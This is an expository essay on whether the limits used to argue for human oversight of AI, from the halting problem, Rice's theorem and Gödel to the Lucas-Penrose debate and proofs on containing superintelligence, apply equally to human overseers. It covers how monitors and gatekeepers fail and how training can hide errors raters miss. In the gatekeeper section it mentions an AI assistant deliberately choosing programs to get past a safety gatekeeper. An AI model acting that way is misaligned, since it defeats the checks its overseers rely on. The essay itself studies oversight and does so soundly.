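# Limits shared by humans and AI systems, and what they mean for human oversight

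## What a shared limit is and what an overseer has to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many writers on AI recommend it for a much wider range of systems. Many of the theorems and experiments commonly used to argue that no AI system can be fully reliable, and that a human must therefore check its work, also apply to people. Where they do, it is not obvious what the human check adds.

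The argument has stronger and weaker forms. *Liberating Logic in the Age of AI* (2025), on computational thinking and how to teach it, concludes from the flaws of present tools that human oversight is "indispensable". A University of Cambridge news release about a 2022 paper by Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen opens by saying that humans are usually good at recognising their mistakes and AI systems are not. It later traces the AI systems' difficulty to mathematical results by Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel, and adds that the open problem behind the paper concerned the limits of intelligence for both humans and machines. This later material does not support the opening contrast between humans and AI systems.

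Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue more carefully in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. AI models and the programs that monitor them run on digital computers, so everything they do is rule-following in Turing's precise sense. Rules and records alone cannot supply every judgement a system needs, so something must come from outside, and Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement is a structural requirement. By their own account, though, data, sensors and automated checkers can supply what is missing, and people remain necessary because somebody must have the authority to set the goal. That is a decent reason for keeping people in charge, but not for expecting them to catch errors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that human checkers sometimes miss errors and sometimes make correct answers wrong.

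A *shared limit* is a limit that someone cites against AI although its proof or evidence applies equally to human reasoners. Such a limit does not by itself show that human oversight would improve reliability. The argument also needs the premise that the human overseer either is free of the limit or has it but makes errors in different places. The stronger version of this premise is *privileged access*, the assumption that the overseer can tell what is true where the AI system cannot.

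### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Many of these theorems descend from one about computer programs. Some programs finish and stop, and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single method that can tell which any given program will do. Turing (1936) proved in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* that no method exists for a closely related problem, telling whether a machine will keep printing digits forever. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey later gave a short proof for the halting problem itself.

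Strachey (1965) begins by supposing that the method, T, exists. T returns True for any program that eventually stops and False for any program that runs forever. Let P be a program that runs T on P itself, then starts over if the result is True and stops if it is False. If T returns True, P runs forever, so True was wrong. If T returns False, P stops, so False was wrong. Neither answer is right, so T cannot exist. Proofs like this, which take a procedure and construct a question on which it must fail, are called *diagonal arguments*.

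The proof shows that no single method is right about every program. It does not show that there is a program whose behaviour nobody can work out. T fails on P, but another method may be right about P and fail on a different program. Existing tools can automatically prove that many real programs always finish. Anyone can also confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but a program that is still running after a week has not been shown to run forever.

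The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A physical computer has only finitely many internal states, so if nothing disturbs it, it must eventually stop or start repeating itself, and in principle one could wait to see which happens. But a machine with a million two-way switches has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, a number with about 300,000 digits, so this method is useless in practice.

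Henry Gordon Rice extended the result beyond stopping in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, suppose a method could decide whether any program returns the square of whatever number it receives. To find out whether a program A stops, we could write a new program that first runs A and then squares its input. The new program squares numbers exactly when A stops, so the method would solve the halting problem. The theorem applies only to behaviour, and it is easy to decide whether a program's text contains the word "delete". The theorem also permits tools that err on the side of caution or accept only programs written in a restricted style.

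### Finding an answer and checking one

A person can reliably check some answers that they could never have found, without trusting whoever supplied them. For example, someone looking for two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051 might try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). They would fail twenty-two times before reaching 83, which works because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone given that answer can check it with one multiplication. For a number of several hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but finding the factors by trial would take longer than the computer would last.

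Much of the hope for human oversight depends on tasks being like this, but not all of them are. A completed run proves that a program stops, but no method can confirm in general that a program never stops. The claim "this software will never leak a password" looks much more like the claim that a program never stops.

Workflows can also remove the advantage by requiring the overseer to correct the output rather than simply abort the task. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to classify the ways of putting a person into an automated process. It reports that none of the ten design patterns in a published catalogue has the person simply abort; they call for a correction instead. A person must be about as good at the job as the machine to correct its output, but needs only to recognise that something is wrong to abort the task.

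### Four kinds of limit

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects several dozen limits of this kind and groups them by mechanism into deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. To compare people with machines, we need to add a category for psychology. We can leave out trade-offs because they concern aims that nobody can satisfy all at once, such as the conditions for a perfect voting system, and have little to do with who makes mistakes.

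For some questions, such as the halting problem and those covered by Rice's theorem, no procedure can give the right answer in every case. For others, a procedure exists but would need more time or memory than anyone has. Examples include factoring a very large number by trial division and waiting for the computer with a million switches to repeat itself.

There are also questions that the available data cannot settle, however clever or patient the reasoner. Li and colleagues give the example of a reference in a scientific paper, with authors, title, journal and year. They report that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. Nobody can tell from the paper's text alone whether a cited work exists, because a real reference and an invented one may look exactly alike. If they do, a checker that reads only the text must give the same verdict on both, so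 it is wrong about one of them. Adding more checkers that read the same text does not help, and neither does replacing the program with a person. Searching the literature does help, and a program can do that too.

Finally, people's judgement fails in known ways. Chiodo and colleagues mention research in which radiologists became more pessimistic about prostate scans later in the day. This is a *systematic error*, which recurs on a particular kind of question, so neither repeating the judgement nor asking more tired radiologists will remove it. The evidence for such errors comes from experiments, usually on people first, and only further experiments can show whether machines make the same errors. Brcic and Yampolskiy remarked in 2021 that human-centred limits seemed to be poorly researched and measured.

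### What an overseer does

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. In their example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, clinicians act on the marks, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The easiest way to achieve this is to take over when the system fails. Spotting the system's errors is harder. The hardest way is to override wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone so consistently that the person and the system together perform better than either alone.

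An *overseer* here is anyone who checks, scores or can stop what an AI system does. How much an overseer can contribute depends on the set-up. Chiodo and colleagues compare versions of a route planner. One offers the driver a single route to accept or refuse, and another offers several routes to choose from. A third asks the driver when they want to travel, what they must carry and who else is coming, and computes a little more after each reply. A driver who can only accept or refuse has no influence on the route, though refusing may still prevent an accident.

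Overseers also shape systems before anyone uses them. Developers commonly show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model to predict what people prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. This puts *optimisation pressure* on the raters' judgement, meaning that training reinforces whatever the raters approve, including answers that are wrong in ways they do not notice.

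That becomes more worrying as systems improve. Chiodo and colleagues point out that human supervisors may struggle to meaningfully oversee a system whose abilities exceed their own across many fields. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Several of these methods assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. One example is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.

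### Three questions for every case

*Does the proof or evidence cover humans too?* Researchers do not always check this. Brcic and Yampolskiy examined a proof, published by Yampolskiy, that people cannot keep an advanced AI under explicit control, in which the system carries out orders literally. The proof uses a self-defeating order much like Strachey's program P. They found that it applies to any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to control in this way, including a human, and even to a person's attempts at self-control. A proof that also covers humans cannot show that AI is less controllable than an employee.

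An overseer who shares a limit with a system can still be useful, but how useful depends on how often the two fail on the same questions. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer misjudges one answer in ten. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, about 10 wrong answers get through. If the reviewer misjudges exactly the answers that the system got wrong, all 100 get through, even though the reviewer's error rate is still one in ten. Errors that several judges tend to make on the same questions are called *correlated errors*. Optimisation pressure can produce them where there were none, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and keeps the rest.

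Independent mistakes are not enough for success, either. In the same example, the reviewer with unrelated mistakes also rejects about 90 correct answers. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. For the halting problem, combining different methods doesn't remove the limit. Two methods may fail on different programs, but a rule for combining them is itself a method, so it fails on its own program P.

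An overseer's task often does not need the ability that the limit denies. For example, a person can check proposed factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, without being able to find the factors. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect verdict on every program, but an overseer may be free to reject any program that comes without a proof of safety, although this means rejecting some safe ones. Li and colleagues list similar ways around their own impossibility result, which concerns a system's behaviour over an unlimited future: the checker can examine only a finite stretch of that behaviour, accept a probability instead of certainty, or abstain. They also point out that people can delegate these easier checks to models. An easier task therefore helps oversight, but it does not show that the overseer should be human.

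### Whether people are computable

Whether a theorem about programs covers people depends on what people are. Turing's analysis started from a person, since a "computer" in 1936 was someone who did calculations. He imagined this person working on squared paper, taking in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. The person could be in only finitely many "states of mind", because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. At each step, the person changes one symbol or shifts attention a short way along the paper, and may also change state of mind. A machine can copy every such step. For readers uneasy about states of mind, Turing replaced them with written notes that the person leaves after each step, explaining how to carry on.

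So the limit covers a person who follows a definite method. The claim that all human judgement comes down to some definite method goes further, and people often confuse the two. The claim about methods is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it. Kurzweil's *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2* states it as the view that a problem no Turing machine can solve is also beyond human thought, which is much stronger than Turing's argument supports. The philosopher Jack Copeland calls the move from the first claim to the second the Church–Turing fallacy. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes how a contributor to a 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science opened a new copy and found a perfect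 example of the fallacy in their own entry.

The idea that people are computable and resource-bounded is therefore a modelling assumption. It means that some program could in principle give the same judgements as a given person, and that the person has limited time, memory and attention. Brcic and Yampolskiy explicitly assume computability for all intelligent behaviour that achieves its goals. Hardly anyone disputes that people have limited resources. The claim that people are computable is disputed, but only the limits on what procedures can compute depend on it. Even if no program could imitate a reader's mind, an invented reference would still look real to that reader, and tiredness would still affect them.

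The best-known opponents are the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argue from Gödel's theorem that people can see truths no machine can prove. Such a power would help an overseer only if it made people's judgments correct, and doing something no program can do does not ensure that. Chiodo and colleagues model the human as an *oracle*, a box outside the program that answers questions the developer could not program. They state that the answers may be mistaken or may depend on a coin toss, which nobody can program in advance but which would be useless for oversight.

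Suppose a person could always tell whether an ordinary program halts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends Turing's argument to show that even a machine that can consult an oracle for halting cannot decide which machines of its own kind halt. But today's AI systems are ordinary programs, so an overseer who could always tell whether such programs halt would have privileged access to some facts about them. Lucas and Penrose would have to show that people have something like this ability.

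## Gödel's theorem and the claim that people see truths machines cannot

Lucas and Penrose based their argument on two theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Both concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms (starting statements that need no proof) together with rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough that a machine could check any proof. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement it can express, including 0 = 1.

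### The incompleteness theorems

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has some statement it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a sentence about numbers could also be about what a system proves. For any such system F, he could then construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". Suppose F did prove G. The proof would be a finite text, and F has enough arithmetic to check it, so F would also prove "F proves G". That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because that is what it states.

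The same reasoning can be carried out in F, so F itself proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent F can do. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

Neither theorem shows that some truths are beyond all proof. Anyone can add G to F as a new axiom, and the larger system then proves G, although it has an unprovable sentence of its own. People can also prove a system consistent by using a principle that the system itself cannot prove, as Gerhard Gentzen did in 1936 for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

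### Turing's reply

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the objection that results like these prove machines have a limitation that the human intellect does not. He used his own theorem as an example. Suppose we describe a second machine to a machine that answers yes-or-no questions, and ask whether the second machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. If we tailor the description to the machine we are questioning, it will either answer wrongly or never answer.

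Turing replied that the objectors had only stated, without proof, that people have no such limit. He accepted that people genuinely feel superior when they know the machine's answer must be wrong, but he thought they give wrong answers too often themselves to be very pleased about it. They also beat only the one machine for which they built the question, and another machine may answer it correctly. Turing wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might be other machines cleverer again.

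### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules, the statements the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, the system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce. A person outside the system can follow Gödel's argument and see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that the person can do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

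An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine, but that would make a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Lucas also considered a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences without end. A finite rule must still generate the additions, so this machine also has a Gödel sentence, which is not among those it adds. Lucas described the dispute as a game in which his opponent names any machine and he finds something it cannot do.

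Lucas also answered Turing this way. Another machine may well succeed where the first failed, but someone who thinks the mind is a machine must say it is some particular machine, and Lucas needed to beat only that one. The answer is fair, but it makes the argument less useful as a case for human oversight, because Lucas was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. He granted that machines are undoubtedly superior in some respects.

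Penrose gave a similar argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, but used Turing's theorem instead of Gödel's, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains. Suppose mathematicians follow some procedure to establish that certain computations never stop, and they know the procedure is sound, meaning it never gives a false result. Turing's construction then supplies a computation that never stops but on which the procedure gives no verdict. Because they know the procedure is sound, the mathematicians can work out that this computation never stops, so they must be using more than the procedure.

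In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find out what is true by a method they could know to be sound, a conclusion that *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes. This leaves open the possibility that they follow a sound method without being able to know that it is sound. The same book contains a new argument intended to rule that out. It goes roughly as follows:

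1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. On the supposition in step 1, F′ also captures her reasoning, so F′ both can and cannot establish the sentence. The supposition must be false, whichever system F is.

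In this version, she does not have to examine F for errors. Her confidence in F comes entirely from her confidence in herself.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

The standard reply to Lucas comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Gödel's argument proves only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. A person outdoes the machine only by knowing that F is consistent. To outdo every machine, people would need to tell whether any given system is consistent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls highly implausible.

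Recognising whether any given formal system is consistent is as hard as the halting problem. A program can list everything that a system F proves and stop if it finds a contradiction, so F is consistent exactly when this program runs forever. For any program, we can also write down a system that is consistent exactly when that program never stops. Someone who could always recognise consistency could therefore solve the halting problem, which no machine can do. Lucas's argument assumes from the start that people have this ability, but it was meant to establish that people can do something no machine can.

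Putnam had raised this objection with Lucas in conversation. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than settled policy. People give up contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine could assert anything. He added that people can argue informally for their own consistency and must assume it in order to think. But having to assume something does not make it true, as noted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lucas mentioned naive set theory, a common-sense theory of collections that seemed natural until people found a contradiction in it.

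Penrose's later argument has the same problem at step 2. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that assuming we know ourselves to be sound is enough to produce a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts that mathematicians are sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody refuted it until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes by their own standards and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count. McDermott finds this too vague. This standard would also be little help to an overseer, who needs to know whether a proof is unassailable before relying on it.

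Another difficulty is that people can construct a system's Gödel sentence only if they know what the system is. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that a system matching a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to understand. A person could then be a machine without being able to find out which one. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him work out the sentence.

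Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, replied that Lucas's argument looked like a logical conjuring trick. His counterexample was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so he cannot assert it if he is consistent, and the sentence is therefore true. Anyone else can say that it is true, but this hardly shows that everyone else has a mental power Lucas lacks. The comparison is loose, because "assert" in English is much less precise than "prove" in a formal system, and some have defended Lucas on this point. Still, the example shows how someone can be unable to state a truth merely because it is about them.

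*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing but agree less about where the arguments go wrong.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are diophantine problems (problems about whole-number solutions to equations) that the human mind can never solve. Both may be true.

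Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the reasoning for an idealised mind that has unlimited time and proves only truths. If some machine produces exactly the statements this mind can prove, then all of the machine's statements are true, so it is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem there is some truth it cannot produce. The mind proves the same statements as the machine, so it can never prove that truth either.

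Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think he had proved it. He saw that his theorems allow a mind to be equivalent to a machine, as long as the mind can never know with mathematical certainty that this machine is correct. Such a mind could not fully understand how it works, and might wrongly conclude from this that it has no limits.

Koellner tests how far the argument can go by generously assuming that the idealised mind never errs and knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. These assumptions are enough to prove Gödel's either-or conclusion, but results by the logicians Reinhardt and Carlson show that they are not enough to prove that the mind surpasses every machine. This is a serious problem for Lucas's argument and for Penrose's 1989 argument. Penrose's 1994 argument uses a stronger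 notion of truth, so it needs separate treatment.

Even if Gödel's belief were correct, it would not help much with oversight. His idealised mind has unlimited time and makes no mistakes, and no one who reviews software meets those conditions.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem separates people from AI systems without claiming that people can outdo every machine. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which appeared at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The result depends on how they define these three properties.

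Here, an AI system takes a question and either answers it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know". It is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, and abstaining does not count as wrong. A system that behaves randomly is accurate only if every answer it has any chance of giving is correct.

A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes the system is accurate. They may base this assumption on a proof, testing or both, and they may be mistaken. A system can also be accurate without anyone trusting it.

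A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever some human has a provably correct answer to a question, the system has at least some chance of answering it correctly. This standard is very demanding. A system that solved every problem in a textbook would still fail to meet it if it could never solve one contrived puzzle whose answer a human could prove.

The main example is a system A that examines computer programs. For each program, A outputs "well-behaved" (the program stops on every input), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always finishes and always gives the same output for the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan then write what they call the Gödel program, which does the following:

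1. Run A on the text of this very program.
2. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, return 0 and stop.

This is nearly Strachey's program P, except that A may now abstain. Suppose A is accurate. If A output "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and A would be wrong, so A never gives that answer. The program therefore reaches line 3 and stops, which means it is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be wrong, so A must output "don't know".

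Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved. They then have a short proof of something A can never output, so A does not have human-level reasoning.

The full version also covers systems that behave randomly or sometimes run forever. This Gödel program receives two inputs, a program P and a text T that is supposed to be a complete record of A running on P. It works like this:

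1. Check whether T is a valid record of A examining P. If it is not, stop.
2. If T ends with "well-behaved", check whether P can take the pair (P, T) as its input. If it can, run P on that pair, put the word "Not" in front of the result, and return this as the output.
3. If T ends in any other way, return 0.

Checking a finished record always ends, even if A itself sometimes runs forever. The only step that might not end is running P, and the program runs P only when A has certified that P stops on every input. So if A is accurate, the Gödel program always stops.

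Suppose there were a record in which A certifies the Gödel program itself. If the program were given its own text and this record as its two inputs, its output would have to be the word "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible for any finite text. So no such record exists. This last step requires A to be accurate, although the published version omits this condition. If A were inaccurate, the program could call itself forever and never produce an output. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes that A is accurate.

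Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating each step of a program as a move and stopping as the goal. They also give a version with a time limit, in which a program runs A to find out whether the program itself will stop within, say, a billion steps. The program stops if A outputs that it will not, and otherwise loops forever. If A gave that output quickly, the program would stop in time and A would be wrong. An accurate A must therefore run for almost the full billion steps or abstain, while a person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program will not stop in time. So the separation does not depend on unlimited time or memory.

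### Systems that are only roughly right

Few people expect an AI system never to be wrong, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement. Suppose A is randomized and outputs "halts" for a certain program on 60% of its runs. A is *calibrated* if the program's real chance of halting is within 25 percentage points of that figure, or between 35% and 85%. The same rule applies to the output "does not halt". A may also abstain on every run, and calibration then requires nothing.

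The Panigrahy and Sharan program for this case runs A repeatedly on the program's own text and uses a statistical test to judge whether A outputs "halts" more than half the time. If the test indicates that it does, the program loops forever. Otherwise, the program stops. The test gives the right result at least 99% of the time, unless A outputs "halts" exactly half the time.

If A outputs "halts" on more than half of its runs, the program has at most a 1% chance of halting, which is far too low for a calibrated A. If A outputs "halts" on some runs but fewer than half, the program has at least a 99% chance of halting, which is too high. If the rate is exactly half, the test will probably never finish, so the program has at most a 10% chance of halting, but calibration requires at least 25%. A calibrated A therefore never outputs "halts". The program then halts with a probability of at least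 99%, and people who assume that A is calibrated can prove this.

The published theorem makes the stronger claim that A must abstain on every run, but the proof does not quite establish this. It rules out the output "halts", but because the definition allows an error of 25 points, A could output "does not halt" on about a quarter of its runs and still be calibrated. This makes little difference to the main point, since A still never gives the right answer.

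### Replacing the person and replacing the machine

The two tests below examine whether the theorem separates people from machines or only one reasoner from another. Panigrahy and Sharan do not carry out these tests, but both follow from the definitions in their paper.

A program can take the person's place in this argument. The proof that A's Gödel program stops takes a few lines and has one special premise, that A is accurate. If a second program, B, can write simple proofs and is given that premise, it can prove that A's Gödel program is well-behaved and output that answer. This leads to no contradiction, because the Gödel program runs A, not B.

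B can even be the same AI model as A. Suppose that A is a language model with a fixed prompt. The same model with a different prompt, which includes the statement that A is accurate, is a different system under the theorem, so it can give the correct answer without triggering the loop. Adding that statement to A's own prompt doesn't have the same effect, because it creates a new system with its own Gödel program, and the new system must abstain on that program if it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan make the same point about retraining A to solve its own Gödel program.

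We can replace A with a person. Suppose Ruth reviews programs and has one hour to mark each as "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose also that some program R would always give the same marks as Ruth. This assumes that people are computable, which Lucas and Penrose would reject. We can then write a Gödel program for Ruth. This program runs R on its own text, loops forever if the mark is "well-behaved", and otherwise stops.

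If Ruth is accurate, she will not mark this program "well-behaved", so it will stop. A colleague who trusts her can prove this in a few lines. Ruth might go through the same proof if she knew that R was a model of her. But if she then marked the program "well-behaved", it would loop forever and she would be wrong. By the theorem's definition, Ruth does not have human-level reasoning, and neither does her colleague, since we could write a Gödel program for the colleague too.

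So the theorem also applies to people if they are computable. Even if they are not, it gives no reason to prefer a person to program B as the outside checker of A.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is error-prone and limited in its resources, and they say they are not arguing that it is strictly superior to AI. They claim that for any accurate and trusted system, there are questions that people can answer and the system cannot. This is true, but it does not depend on people being special. Panigrahy and Sharan also stress that their examples are worst cases, and that an accurate system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

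### What an outside checker adds

In the theorem, the person supplies an answer where A abstains. They can do so because they assume that A is never wrong, so they are not catching A in a mistake. An overseer usually cannot make that assumption, because a large part of the job is finding out whether the system is wrong.

The assumption can also mislead people. Suppose people trust A after extensive testing, but A is inaccurate and outputs "well-behaved" for its own Gödel program. The program then loops forever, while everyone who trusts A has what looks like a proof that the program stops.

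An outside checker can therefore settle some questions that the system it checks must leave open, provided the checker has good grounds for relying on that system. The checker can be a person, a second program, or the same model in a different set-up, because the question was built around the system and not around the checker. The checker will have a Gödel program of its own, and so will any computable procedure that combines the checker's verdicts with the system's.

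## Proofs that no procedure can certify every AI system as safe

Each Gödel program defeats one particular checker. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied Turing's theorem to safety more directly. They considered a procedure that would examine any program and its input and correctly report whether running the program would harm people. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. For any program T, we can write a new program that does the following:

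1. Run T in isolation, so that it cannot affect anything outside the computer.
2. If T finishes, carry out a harmful action.

The new program does harm exactly when T stops. A procedure that always recognised harmful programs could therefore be used to determine whether any given T stops, which no procedure can do. So whether a program is harmful is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure gives the correct answer in every case. The proof needs only one definitely harmful action, not a full definition of harm.

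This result is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and that its input, which they describe as the state of the world, may contain any program. They conclude that no procedure can tell in every situation whether the machine will do harm. This follows if the machine actually runs whatever program its input contains, including the harmful last step, but not if it could do so and never would. They also quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. People can therefore also run any program, and this does not make them impossible to contain.

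"Contain" also has a demanding meaning here. The control strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act in every other case. A strategy that never lets the machine act fails only the second requirement. The theorem shows that no strategy can always meet both requirements, which is a much weaker claim than the title of the Max Planck Society's press announcement, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Alfonseca and colleagues write that a checker will, at best, have a small but positive error rate, but those errors can all be refusals of harmless programs.

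### Evidence that a program is safe

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The assistant can write any program, with no limit on time or memory. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, it must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives, and it must eventually answer every request.

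If a program opens the safe, a record of its steps up to that point proves the violation. One rulebook can therefore cover every program that breaks this rule, but none can cover every program that keeps it without also approving some that break it. For the other two rules, no rulebook can cover even all the violations, because two reports that differ in length may match in the end if one program run is slow, and an unanswered request may still get an answer.

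Many safe programs can be proved safe, but some are very hard to certify. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote the paper. A human gatekeeper could not have certified the program either, though anyone could have refused to run it.

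Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that is acceptable under the rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers, and each was only about 940 characters longer than its checker.

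Such programs seem to be rare unless someone designs them. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of those that Pérez-Acle could classify were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. He cautions that the simulation does not measure how often real AI systems would write troublesome programs. An assistant trying to get past the gatekeeper would not choose its programs at random.

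### Replacing the checker with a person

These theorems are about procedures, and people can follow procedures too. In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, an independent draft on the limits of AI systems, Buono (2026) raises the objection that humans are also finite and so have the same limit. Buono concedes this, at least if we model human mathematical reasoning as a finite formal system.

Suppose Ruth, the reviewer in the earlier example, has unlimited time and a handbook that specifies every step of her work, and that following it always leads her to the right verdict about whether a program does harm. If we give her the program that runs T and then does harm, we can tell from her verdict whether T stops. A machine could follow the same handbook, so a machine could solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no handbook can make Ruth right about every program.

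The theorem also applies when Ruth works alongside an automatic tool, because the tool, her handbook and any rule for combining their verdicts form one longer procedure. Still, if neither Ruth nor the tool ever approves an unsafe program, accepting approval from either will let through more of the safe ones. But a second tool that followed Ruth's handbook would add just as much as she does.

Real reviewers are less predictable than this, but unpredictability does not remove the limit. Pérez-Acle considers a checker that flips coins and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every program. A machine could go through the possible coin-flip sequences until one verdict had more than half of the total probability. That verdict would always be right, so the machine would solve an undecidable problem without flipping any coins, which is impossible.

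The remaining possibility is that human judgement is not computable at all. Even then, checking all three of Pérez-Acle's rules would require more than the ability to tell whether any ordinary program stops. Someone with that ability could enforce the rule about the safe, but could not always tell whether a program keeps its secret or answers every request.

### Systems that change themselves

A certificate for today's version of a system may not hold for tomorrow's. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite their own code. In this model, an update rule takes any program and produces its next version. The theorem makes these assumptions:

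- What the new version does depends only on what the old version does, and not on how its code is written.
- A program that never answers counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.
- The update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. An unsafe program that stays unsafe counts as unchanged. Keeping the same status is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

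The paper then draws the stronger conclusion that even if we know the current version is safe, no procedure can tell whether the next one will be. This does not follow from the theorem. An update rule that turns every program into one that never answers meets all the assumptions, but the next version is always unsafe, so prediction is easy. The theorem still holds for this rule, but only because no procedure can always tell which programs were safe to begin with.

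The stronger conclusion is true for some other update rules. Suppose the current version receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and answers "yes" if T has stopped by then and "no" otherwise. This program is harmless and always answers. The next version, given n, checks the old version's answers for every number up to n. It does harm if any of them is "yes" and otherwise answers "no". The new version is therefore safe exactly when T never stops. A reviewer could know everything about the safety of the current version and still have to solve the halting problem to approve the update.

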